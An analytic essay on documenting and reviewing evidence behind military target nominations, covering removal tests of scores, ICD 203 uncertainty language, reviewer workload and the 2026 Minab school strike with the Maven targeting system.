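Staff can check whether an item affected the result by removing the item and running the model again. This works for learned scores as well as text, and staff don't need to understand the model's weights.

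Suppose the network that scores Building 14 handles the evidence well and in effect reproduces the odds calculation for R1, R2 and R4, with a ratio of 3 for each. It counts the call once, whether the call arrives as R2, R3 or both, and gives the stale R5 no weight.

| Items removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | |
| R1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| R2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R4 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
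| R5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R2 and R3 together | 0.50 | −0.25 |

When staff remove R2, the call still reaches the network through R3, and when they remove R3, it still arrives through R2. Because the network treats the copy correctly, neither removal shows a change. A reviewer who saw only the single removals would conclude that the nomination depended on the informant and the vehicles, and that it would not matter if the militia had staged the call. But the call counts for as much as either the informant or the vehicles. Removing R5 also shows no change, but because the network ignores it.

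If a network wrongly counted all five items as independent, removing any one of them would lower its score only from 0.96 to 0.90. Each item would look unimportant, although the five together had raised the score from 0.10 to 0.96. Staff can partly correct for this by comparing odds, which fall by a factor of 3 with each removal.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of an item hide its effect. The researchers gave four models six-page extracts from long documents in which the fact needed to answer a question appeared more than once. When they covered the place the benchmark listed as the source, 76 to 94 percent of the previously correct answers remained correct, compared with 20 to 53 percent when they covered every copy they had found. For 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, testing only the listed source would have missed that the answer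 depended on the fact. Each model was tested on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was large in all four.

A test that measures contribution by removing one source at a time fails completely when every source has an exact duplicate. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of AI agents in which every member has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so the test gives every agent a contribution of zero.

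A more thorough method, the Shapley value, averages an item's effect over all the orders in which the items could arrive. If effects are measured in log odds, R1 and R4 would each receive a third of the credit for Building 14, and R2 and R3 a sixth each. Staff would still have to add the two sixths to see how much the call mattered. The method needs a run for every possible subset of items, so five items need 32 runs and 20 items need more than a million. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, such as six.

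Removing items by origin takes much less computation. Building 14 has four origins, so four reruns are enough if the "derived from" field links R3 to R2. Without that link, software has to look for copies. The detector that Yuan and colleagues built found only about half of the pages with copies, but removing those still revealed most of the hidden dependence. For a short list, staff can also remove each pair of items in turn, which takes ten runs for five items and would expose R2 and R3 even if nobody had suspected a connection.

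A result can also change on a rerun for reasons unrelated to the item. Yuan and colleagues found that covering random lines changed 4 to 10 percent of correct answers, and that GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes changed its answer when the input was identical. Staff should therefore repeat the original run unchanged, and also rerun it with something irrelevant removed. They should run all these tests before approval and save the results, because a retrained model may weigh the same items differently.

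The record for Building 14 could then list R1 to R5 as inputs and, in a separate field, show that the score falls by 0.25 when R1, R4 or the call is removed and does not change when R5 is removed. With the model's version beside those figures, a reviewer could see that the score depended on three origins and that losing any one would reduce it to even odds.

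## Stating the judgment and its uncertainty under ICD 203

A probability of 0.75 for Building 14 is only a number, whether written rules or a neural network produced it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, requires US intelligence agencies to express such a result as a judgment, in words with fixed meanings, and to give the reasons for it and the doubts about it.

### The standards

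ICD 203 has five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft standards", which contain most of the detail.

| Tradecraft standard | What it would mean for Building 14 |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | An account of R1 to R5 and of how the tool combined them |
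| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | A likelihood, a statement of confidence, and the reasons for both |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | What the caller said, kept apart from the inference that he meant Building 14 |
| 4. Analyse alternatives | Other uses of the building that would explain the same evidence |
| 5. Show relevance and implications | What the finding means for the commander's decision |
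| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The main judgment first, with significant contrary information |
| 7. Explain change or consistency | Why the judgment differs from the previous one |
| 8. Make accurate judgments | A claim definite enough for somebody to check later |
| 9. Use visual information where appropriate | A map whose markers also meet the other standards |

The sixth standard partly fills the gap that ICD 206 leaves over contrary reports. A product should acknowledge a significant report that Building 14 is a clinic, even if the analyst disbelieves it. The ninth standard also matters more to targeting than its place in the list suggests. ODNI allows a product to be entirely visual, but its analysis should still meet the other standards, so they also apply to a marker labelled "command post" on a fused map.

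The directive covers every analytic product of the intelligence agencies. Analysts adapt how they apply it to suit the product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. A hurried nomination could therefore be short, but it would still need a likelihood and an explanation. A command's targeting staff outside the agencies would have to follow the directive only if their own rules adopted it.

ODNI first issued ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015. A technical amendment in late 2022 gave more independence to the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' concerns about bias or political pressure. A later amendment, probably from June 2023, requires annual training in the standards. Neither amendment changed the standards, which are worded the same in the unamended text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. ODNI's list of directives, archived by July 2026, still includes ICD 203, so the 2015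 wording, with these amendments, appears to be in force.

### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts must express likelihood using one of two sets of seven terms. The last column applies the scale to the odds calculated earlier for Building 14.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability | Building 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 10%, before any evidence |
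| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 25%, with R4 alone |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50%, after R1 proves to be a fabrication |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 75%, with R1, R2 and R4 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 90%, with everything except the copy, R3 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 96%, with all five items |

A tool that counted the copy and the stale entry would raise the judgment two steps, from "likely" to "almost certain". On the ICD 203 scale, a probability of exactly 80 percent fits two terms, and no term covers figures below 1 percent, such as the 0.3 percent for a building that software picked out by searching a whole city.

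Analytic confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns how sound the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. If R1 proves to be a fabrication, Building 14 also has an even chance of being a command post, but the analyst would have low confidence in that figure because one new report could change it greatly. The directive mentions levels such as "high confidence" without defining them.

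Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that Building 14 is likely a command post" may think it is almost certain. With "low confidence that it is likely", the same reader may think it unlikely. A fusion tool that displays "75% confidence" beside a building causes the same confusion, since nobody can tell whether the figure is the likelihood that the building is a command post or the level of confidence in the evidence.

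### Are seven steps too precise?

Fixed terms can suggest that analysts know more than they do. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former analyst in The Cipher Brief, argues that a seven-step scale forces analysts to make overly fine distinctions, and proposes four steps instead. The writer has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The piece's complaint about increments of five percentage points is exaggerated, because "likely" alone covers 25 points.

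The objection still has some force for Building 14, because the 75 percent depends on likelihood ratios that nobody has measured. The other ratios tried earlier gave 47 and 93 percent, so the correct term could be anything from "roughly even chance" to "very likely".

Vaguer words would leave that uncertainty in place and make it harder to see. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) recount that Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what "serious possibility" meant in a 1951 estimate about a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1). Mandel and Tetlock also cite studies in which intelligence forecasts were underconfident, a fault that a coarser scale could make worse.

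The percentages in ICD 203 define its probability terms and do not imply that the analyst knows the probability to within a few points. The analyst addresses that precision in the confidence statement, and can also give a range in the directive's own terms, for example "likely, although the evidence would support anything from a roughly even chance to very likely". A tool that displays 0.75 does imply such precision, so if its inputs are guesses, it should display the term and the range instead.

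### A judgment for Building 14

Suppose the first version of the nomination counted all five items and staff have since corrected it. The new judgment might read:

> Building 14 is likely a militia command post. The previous version of this nomination called this almost certain, but it counted a partner's report that repeats an intercepted call and a database entry that nobody has reviewed for six years. Our confidence in this judgment is low because none of the three independent items that support it directly shows command activity, and nobody has tested the error rates behind the estimate. First, an informant who was right in four of six checked reports says that militia leaders meet in the building. Second, in a call on 3 March, a man was told to bring supplies to the commander's house by the water tower. Third, a classifier found military-type vehicles in an image of the yard taken two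 days ago, and an analyst confirmed them. We assume that the house in the call is Building 14. If it is not, the building has a roughly even chance of being a command post. We also assume that the building's use has not changed since the informant's report and the call. If we cannot rely on that, only the vehicles are evidence of its present use, and it is unlikely to be a command post. The building could instead be a commander's home, which would explain all three items. It could also be a clinic; we have no report of one, but a mistake would be grave. Patients or children at the building, or a second water tower in the district, would make a command post less likely. Couriers or heavy radio traffic would make it more likely.

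ODNI wants products to state an assumption explicitly when an argument hinges on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. The assumption that the building's use has not changed meets both conditions, because the claim is about today and every item of evidence is about an earlier day.

The assumption is riskiest for R5. Citing R5 as "The facility database lists Building 14 as a command post" is accurate, but it presents an old observation as current information. A reviewer could object if the citation instead read "The database listed it as a command post six years ago, and we assume that its use has not changed." The objection would matter because counting R5 raises the judgment one step, to "very likely".

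The explanation of change should also distinguish new information from new reasoning. The drop from "almost certain" to "likely" came from a better count of the same items. If R1 then proved to be a fabrication, the further drop to "roughly even chance" would come from new information about the informant. The counting mistake is a reason to look for the same mistake in the tool's other nominations, while a fabrication would be a reason to check other nominations that cite the informant.

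### How an alternative can change the number

Considering alternatives can change the probability itself. R2 mentions a commander's *house*, and the other two items would fit a house where a commander lives and receives visitors. The 75 percent figure came from comparing a command post with other buildings in general, without treating such a home as a separate possibility.

Suppose that of 100 candidate buildings, 10 are command posts, 10 are commanders' homes and 80 are something else. Each item is as probable at a commander's home as at a command post, and a quarter as probable at the remaining 80 buildings. Each item alone still favours a command post over the average other building by 3 to 1, because

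(10 × 1 + 80 × ¼) / 90 = ⅓.

But with all three items together, the three possibilities have these relative weights:

| Use of the building | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Command post | 10 | 47% |
| Commander's home | 10 | 47% |
| Anything else | 80 × (¼)³ = 1.25 | 6% |

The judgment falls from "likely" to "roughly even chance", although no item has changed. All three items link the building to a commander, but they cannot distinguish his headquarters from his home. A tool that multiplied ratios for "command post" against "not a command post" would miss this. If homes were much rarer among the candidates, the result would stay closer to 75 percent.

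ODNI considers alternatives particularly important when an improbable event could have a severe effect, as a strike on a clinic would. The possibility of a clinic might therefore deserve a sentence even if it falls within the remaining 6 percent. The term for a probability of 4 percent is "almost no chance", and a commander who reads only that could feel reassured about an error that would occur once in 25 such cases.

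Listing alternatives does not guarantee better estimates. Mandel and Tetlock describe an experiment on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which analysts use a table to compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. Analysts who were trained in the technique and used it were more likely than untrained colleagues to make the logical error of giving a possibility a different total probability after splitting it into parts. A program can easily catch one form of this error by checking that the probabilities for a command post, a home and every other use add up to 100 percent.

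### Why a score alone is not enough

A score of 0.75 satisfies none of these standards by itself. If tests on similar buildings show that the score is well calibrated, it can justify the word "likely", but the second standard also requires an explanation of what causes the uncertainty. The score does not describe any source. It combines what the caller said with the inference about which house he meant, and it groups the chances that the building is a home, a depot or a clinic into the remaining 0.25. If the score drops to 0.50 overnight, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the cause was a lie by the informant or an engineer retraining the network.

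A language model could write the missing paragraphs, and they would probably look convincing. Whether a reviewer could tell good paragraphs from bad depends on how reliably people can apply the standards.

### Do raters agree?

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested this with postgraduate students who had no intelligence training. The students rated reports on invented intelligence problems using a slightly simplified version of ODNI's scoring guide, which omitted the standard on explaining change because the problems had no earlier analysis to compare against. The researchers measured agreement with a correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement.

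In the first experiment, 41 students rated 27 reports after studying the guide alone for half an hour. Agreement was 0.294, and their scores correlated weakly (0.293) with those of people who knew the problems well. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups choosing a rating together for a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.612 and the correlation with the experts to 0.614.

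The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The plausible range for the 0.612 was wide, from below zero to 0.894, because only ten reports had three raters. The second experiment also used the reports that had produced the least agreement in the first, so some improvement was likely even without training. Practice helped students agree on how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about how well it described its sources, which is the standard an evidence record depends on most.

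A larger study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), gives firmer numbers. Its 15 raters, who had experience marking essays, trained together for two hours and then rated 64 reports over four days.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

By the usual convention, agreement below 0.40 is poor and agreement of 0.60 or more is good. Marcoci and colleagues therefore recommend at least three raters. Professionals might do better, but real intelligence problems are harder than the self-contained ones in this study. ODNI already has two graders score each product and agree on a result, which a third reviews. A targeting cell that left the check to one officer would be using the arrangement that did worst in the study.

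The raters also complained of "box-ticking". One felt that the guide rewarded reports for using headings to separate kinds of information, even when they separated it badly. Another noticed that a report could score higher by giving a probability with no explanation than by giving one with a wrong explanation. Both complaints matter for machine-written nominations. A language model can include a heading for assumptions in every nomination, whether or not the assumptions under it are the important ones.

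### Does meeting the standards make analysis good?

A report can be wrong even if raters agree perfectly that it met the standards. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, separates three tests of a product: whether it meets the standards, is accurate, and influences a decision. ODNI's graders normally score every tradecraft standard except the eighth, accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to determine. Their regular scores therefore cannot show whether analysts who follow the standards are right more often.

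ODNI did check accuracy on request in a 2016 review of naval intelligence products, and it rated 45 percent of the judgments "unclear". Riehle cites a Canadian study in which only 80 percent of forecasts were clear enough to score. The likelihood scale lets reviewers check later what share of "likely" judgments proved correct, provided each judgment makes a definite claim. A vague judgment such as "Building 14 is associated with the militia" would be safe to write because it would be nearly impossible to score.

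Nominations should be easier to score than forecasts. Building 14 either is or is not a command post on the day of the judgment, while a forecast may depend on a decision a foreign leader has not yet made. But a strike can destroy the evidence, and staff may never learn the truth about buildings they decide not to strike, so a score based only on confirmed strikes could be badly misleading.

An estimate from October 1990 shows how much the results of the three tests can differ. It correctly forecast the violent break-up of Yugoslavia, and Riehle thinks it would have scored well against most of the later standards, but it had little effect on US policy. For a nomination, the more worrying case is the opposite one, in which commanders act on a false judgment. If the militia staged the call in R2 and also sent the informant, this could happen even if analysts described every source carefully,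 stated their assumptions and considered a home and a clinic. Following the standards would at least have led the analysts to consider deception, which ODNI lists among the factors affecting a source's credibility. Mandel and Tetlock complain more broadly that agencies adopted much of their tradecraft because it seemed sensible and did little to test whether it improved accuracy.

### Extending the standards to AI

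The standards do not mention AI. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes what a generative tool would have to do to meet the third and fourth standards. It would have to cite its source documents, mark any words taken directly from them, and give the facts behind any description. For example, if a surveillance team saw a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way down a street, the tool should report those details, not just that he drove "evasively". It would also have to keep its assumptions consistent, update them when new information arrived, and explain why each alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment.

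The same test applies to Building 14. If a model changed "the commander's house" to "the militia's headquarters", it would be replacing information with a judgment, and nobody who read only its summary would notice.

McMahon proposes adding a paragraph to ICD 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The proposal deliberately leaves out data processed by other kinds of AI. This is understandable because analysts may not know where software has sorted or filtered their material, but it means the paragraph would not cover the classifier behind R4 or, probably, a network that scored the building. McMahon also recommends a standing working group and a "pre-mortem", in which one committee imagines how agencies will use AI tools and another works out how that use could lead to an intelligence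 failure.

The amendments to ICD 203 contain no such paragraph, but a separate directive serves part of the same purpose. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of ICD 505, requires agencies to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206 where relevant. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. They must also keep data traceable from inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A developer could argue that logging the inputs is all that is practicable for a learned score, but such a log does not show which items affected the score.

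British researchers have concentrated on how to convey uncertainty to decision-makers. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) ran an exercise with 16 senior officials, using invented classifier results in a scenario about election security. The officials scrutinised the AI results more than they would other intelligence and wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes, and did not consider its results sufficient on their own for high-stakes action. A similar distinction applies to the nomination, where software can detect vehicles much more easily than it can establish why they are there.

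Hughes and colleagues propose reducing a model's technical measurements to two, accuracy and consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". Analysts would use this rating when choosing a likelihood term and writing their confidence statement. Decision-makers would see a simple result and could ask for the details.

The layered presentation would suit a busy reviewer, but the single rating could mislead in targeting. R4's classifier might be rated excellent at finding vehicles, yet its detection alone makes it "unlikely", at 25 percent, that the building is a command post. The rating should therefore affect confidence that vehicles were present, but should not directly raise the likelihood of a command post. Hughes and colleagues expressly excluded operational and tactical decisions from their study, so they did not propose this use in targeting.

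*Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from a US national laboratory, considers how large AI models could express uncertainty so that analysts trust them to the right degree. A newer article in The Cipher Brief warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, and calls for dashboards that show likelihood and confidence in overlays and pop-ups. On a fused map, the marker for Building 14 could show two separate labels, "likely" and "low confidence", and open to display the assumptions and alternatives behind them.

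## Reviewing a nomination from its evidence record

A reviewer who opens the nomination of Building 14 on 12 March must decide whether to pass it to the commander or return it to the staff who prepared it. The finished evidence record has two parts, one for the items and one for the nomination as a whole. As before, the record's details are invented.

| Item | Claim it supports | Grade | Latest date it describes | Origin | Score without that origin |
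|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, informant's report | Militia leaders meet in Building 14 | C3, given before R2 arrived | Unknown; report issued 24 February | Informant; how he knew is unknown | 0.50 |
| R2, intercepted call | A commander has a house by the water tower | B2 | 3 March | The call | 0.50 |
| R3, partner's report | Same as R2 | B2 | 3 March | Derived from R2 | Removed with R2 |
| R4, classifier's detection | Military-type vehicles stood in the yard | F3 | 10 March | Satellite image | 0.50 |
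| R5, database entry | A militia used the building as a command post six years ago | B2 for that date, blank for today | At least six years ago | Facility database | 0.75 |

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Building 14 is a militia command post |
| Newest items on current use | R4 for vehicles, two days old; R2 for a commander, nine days old |
| Contradicting items | None found |
| Where staff searched | Report archive, facility database, list of protected sites |
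| Where staff did not search | Four earlier satellite passes, public maps, imagery analysts' own notes |
| Independent origins | Three (informant, call, image), plus a stale database entry |
| Not yet judged | R4's source, because nobody has tested this classifier in a town; R5 as evidence of current use |
| Main inference | The house in the call is Building 14, because the district map shows one water tower |
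| Judgment | Likely (0.75), low confidence; a roughly even chance if commanders' homes are as common as command posts |

Neither ICD 206 nor the targeting rules call for the two fields on searching. The record includes them because "none found" means little to a reader who does not know where anyone looked.

### The order of reading

The reviewer needs to read the claim first, because nobody can weigh evidence without knowing what it is supposed to prove. The reviewer can read the likelihood last.

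The reviewer next checks the date of the newest item on current use, because this takes seconds and can end the review. If R5 were the only item, the reviewer could return the nomination at once. R4 is two days old, but it concerns vehicles. The newest item that mentions a commander is the call, from nine days earlier.

The next section of the record is for contradicting items. Staff found none, but they did not check images from the satellite's four earlier passes over the yard, and those images could matter more than anything already in the record. At the rates assumed earlier, the classifier finds no vehicles at 10 percent of command posts and 70 percent of other buildings. One clear image of an empty yard would therefore divide the odds by 7, and the probability that the building is a command post would fall from 75 to 30 percent. Four empty images would not divide the odds by 7 four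 times, because pictures of the same yard are not independent.

The reviewer then checks whether any items share an origin, and finds that R2 and R3 come from one call. The reviewer also looks for items that nobody has been able to judge. R4's source is rated F, so the reviewer should open the image and look for the vehicles. The reviewer should read the judgment only after these checks, and compare it with the impression the items left.

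This order departs from ICD 203, which puts the main judgment at the top, where it suits a commander who may read nothing else. A reviewer who reads "likely" first may look for reasons to agree. Nobody appears to have tested either order on targeting staff, though a command could do so with little effort by giving two groups the same faulty records in different orders.

### Eighty-three hours

If a reviewer spends one minute on each of five items, 1,000 nominations take 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. That is a target every 86 seconds. To keep up, a command would need about 11 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

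Eleven people is a small number for a campaign of that size. The number would rise to 32 if three people rated each nomination, as recommended in research on rating reports, and to about 105 if each nomination had 50 items. The pace also slowed. The Arms Control Association reports a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which would take about 29 hours of reading a day at five minutes each.

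Reviewers can also read the evidence records before the day of the strikes. US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, and staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post. Staff could have reviewed the older entries without rushing.

Resolving the nominations that reviewers return is harder than reading the records. If reviewers return 30 percent of 1,000 nominations and each takes half an hour to resolve, that adds 150 hours. The work also requires enough staff. Erfan reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, had cut its team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one. Ten people could have read five items on each of the 1,000 nominations in slightly more than one eight-hour shift, while one person would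 have needed more than ten shifts. That team was never the only check on a target, but Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site in Minab.

### Whether reviewers use the sources they see

Showing people sources can raise their trust without improving their decisions. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

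Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 participants for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. The sources therefore improved people's decisions, which fits the first experiment if sources help mainly the readers who open them.

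Neither experiment involved officers, classified material or a deadline, so both are weak evidence about targeting. They do suggest that asking reviewers whether the record makes them more confident would be close to useless. A command would learn more by planting faults in some practice records, such as an unmarked copy or a clinic on a public map, and counting how many nominations reviewers return for the right reason.

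### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Its sources said investigators did not yet know why staff had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data.

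Satellite images showed the change of use. The Washington Post (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. In 2022, new walls separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing CNN, reported that images from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school's yard (袁, 2026, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*).

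The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official as saying that an analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago. The finding did not spread far enough between agencies to reach the people developing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry.

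That database is the Modernized Integrated Database, which staff use to compile much of a target folder. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to Harici, both systems indicated that information needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency". Xinhua adds that analysts under pressure to supply targets first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, leaving many lower-priority entries unchanged.

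How much would an evidence record have helped? The public accounts allow a reasonable guess, field by field.

| Field | Probable entry for the school | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last observation of current use | Years old, or blank | A warning, like those that commanders bypassed |
| Latest image, with the name of the viewer | Blank, or an old image | The best chance of finding the school |
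| Contradicting items | None found | False reassurance |
| Where staff did not search | Public maps; perhaps the analyst's tool | A reason to look |
| Grade | Good, if it reflected trust in the database | False reassurance |
| Independent origins | Possibly one database entry | A sign that the case was thin |

The field for contradicting items would have missed the 2019 note, because a record can list only what the system holds and the note was stored elsewhere. Staff could have listed the analyst's tool as unsearched only if they had known it existed. The entry for public maps is more promising, since anyone can mark Google Earth as "not searched".

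The entry's age was already known, so another date on the screen might have changed little. A hurried commander cannot learn from a general warning which old entries are likely to be wrong. A recent image would have been more specific. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the related point that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current photographs with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

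Even a recent image helps only if somebody studies it. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. Erfan writes that the separating walls were apparently complete by 2017 and that a 2018 image showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If those accounts are right and the old imagery showed the building clearly enough, it probably showed a school too. The record should therefore name the person who viewed the image and state what question they were answering. It would be better to ask whether the building is part of the base than whether the base is still there.

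Each building with its own aimpoint also needs evidence of how that building is used. The Associated Press found that munitions hit at least five buildings. If a record identified the target only as "Revolutionary Guard compound", good evidence for the naval base would seem to support an attack on every building in the compound.

### Conflicting accounts of Maven

According to Erfan, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

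Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of Semafor's report.

It is also unclear whether software nominated the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not establish that the school was one of them. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 24 July places the school on "preselected lists" of targets. The Minab case is therefore a good test of an evidence record, but weak evidence about how accurately machines nominate targets.

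The accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because the dispute is over who should have noticed that the entry was old. None of them describes Maven mistaking a picture of a school for a naval base. Some staff thought the software would catch the old entry, while the company thought that was someone else's job. A field naming the person or program responsible for checking each item's age would have revealed this misunderstanding before the war.

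### The dead and the inquiry

Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 people, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports. A U.S. Senate letter of 13 July cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children.

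Iranian state media's figure shows how a number can change as outlets pass it on. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total for the dead. CNN gives 168 as the number of children, plus 14 adults, which would make 182. A program that counted these as two reports would count one origin twice and also find that the copies disagreed.

The Pentagon inquiry has been slow to publish anything. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that investigators had given CENTCOM their findings in April. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

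The delay matters for targeting as well as for accountability. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Other entries in the target database may have had the same fault as the Minab entry, so their users needed a warning, just as readers of a recalled report do.

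Bloomberg reported on 15 October, according to Crust News, that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to release the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them since. A UN fact-finding mission found in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, a requirement close to the duty to verify. President Trump told reporters in the summer that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible. On 22 November, *Iran says lawsuits filed in US,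 four European countries over US attack* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that Iran had submitted evidence to courts abroad.

### What changed afterwards

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian in use. CENTCOM has added more open-source intelligence and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Pentagon officials stress that people still decide what to attack.

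The extra sources may matter more than the automated review. A program can find inconsistencies only in the data it receives, and at Minab the contradicting note was in a tool with no link to the target database. A map or a recent public photograph gives the program something to check the nomination against. The Decoder mentions a similar proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

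Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an officer removes that target, the old entry can remain in the database and be used for the next nomination or another command's list. The officer's finding needs to go to whoever maintains the entry, and every nomination that cites the entry should stay suspended until somebody replies.

People may also check less because they expect the software to check more. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly did this before Maven could run such checks. The record should show which sources an automated review covered and how old they were. Without those details, "no inconsistencies found" would be no more useful than an empty field for contradicting items. The same applies when a search finds no match on the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that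 staff knew the list was out of date.

### When to send a nomination back

A reviewer who returns a nomination should attach a question that staff can answer. If the reviewer writes only "insufficient evidence", staff may add another item that repeats the evidence already in the record.

| Reason to return it | Question for staff | Building 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No recent item on current use | What does the newest image show? | Passes, because R2 and R4 are recent |
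| An unanswered contradiction, or an obvious place that nobody searched | What is there? | Goes back for the earlier images and public maps |
| Only one origin, or an unknown one, behind the main claim | Where did the other reports begin? | Passes, with three origins |
| A decisive item that nobody could judge | Who has examined the original? | Passes if the reviewer can see the vehicles in R4's image |
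| A doubtful assumption that would change the judgment | Can anyone check it today? | Goes back to look for a second water tower |

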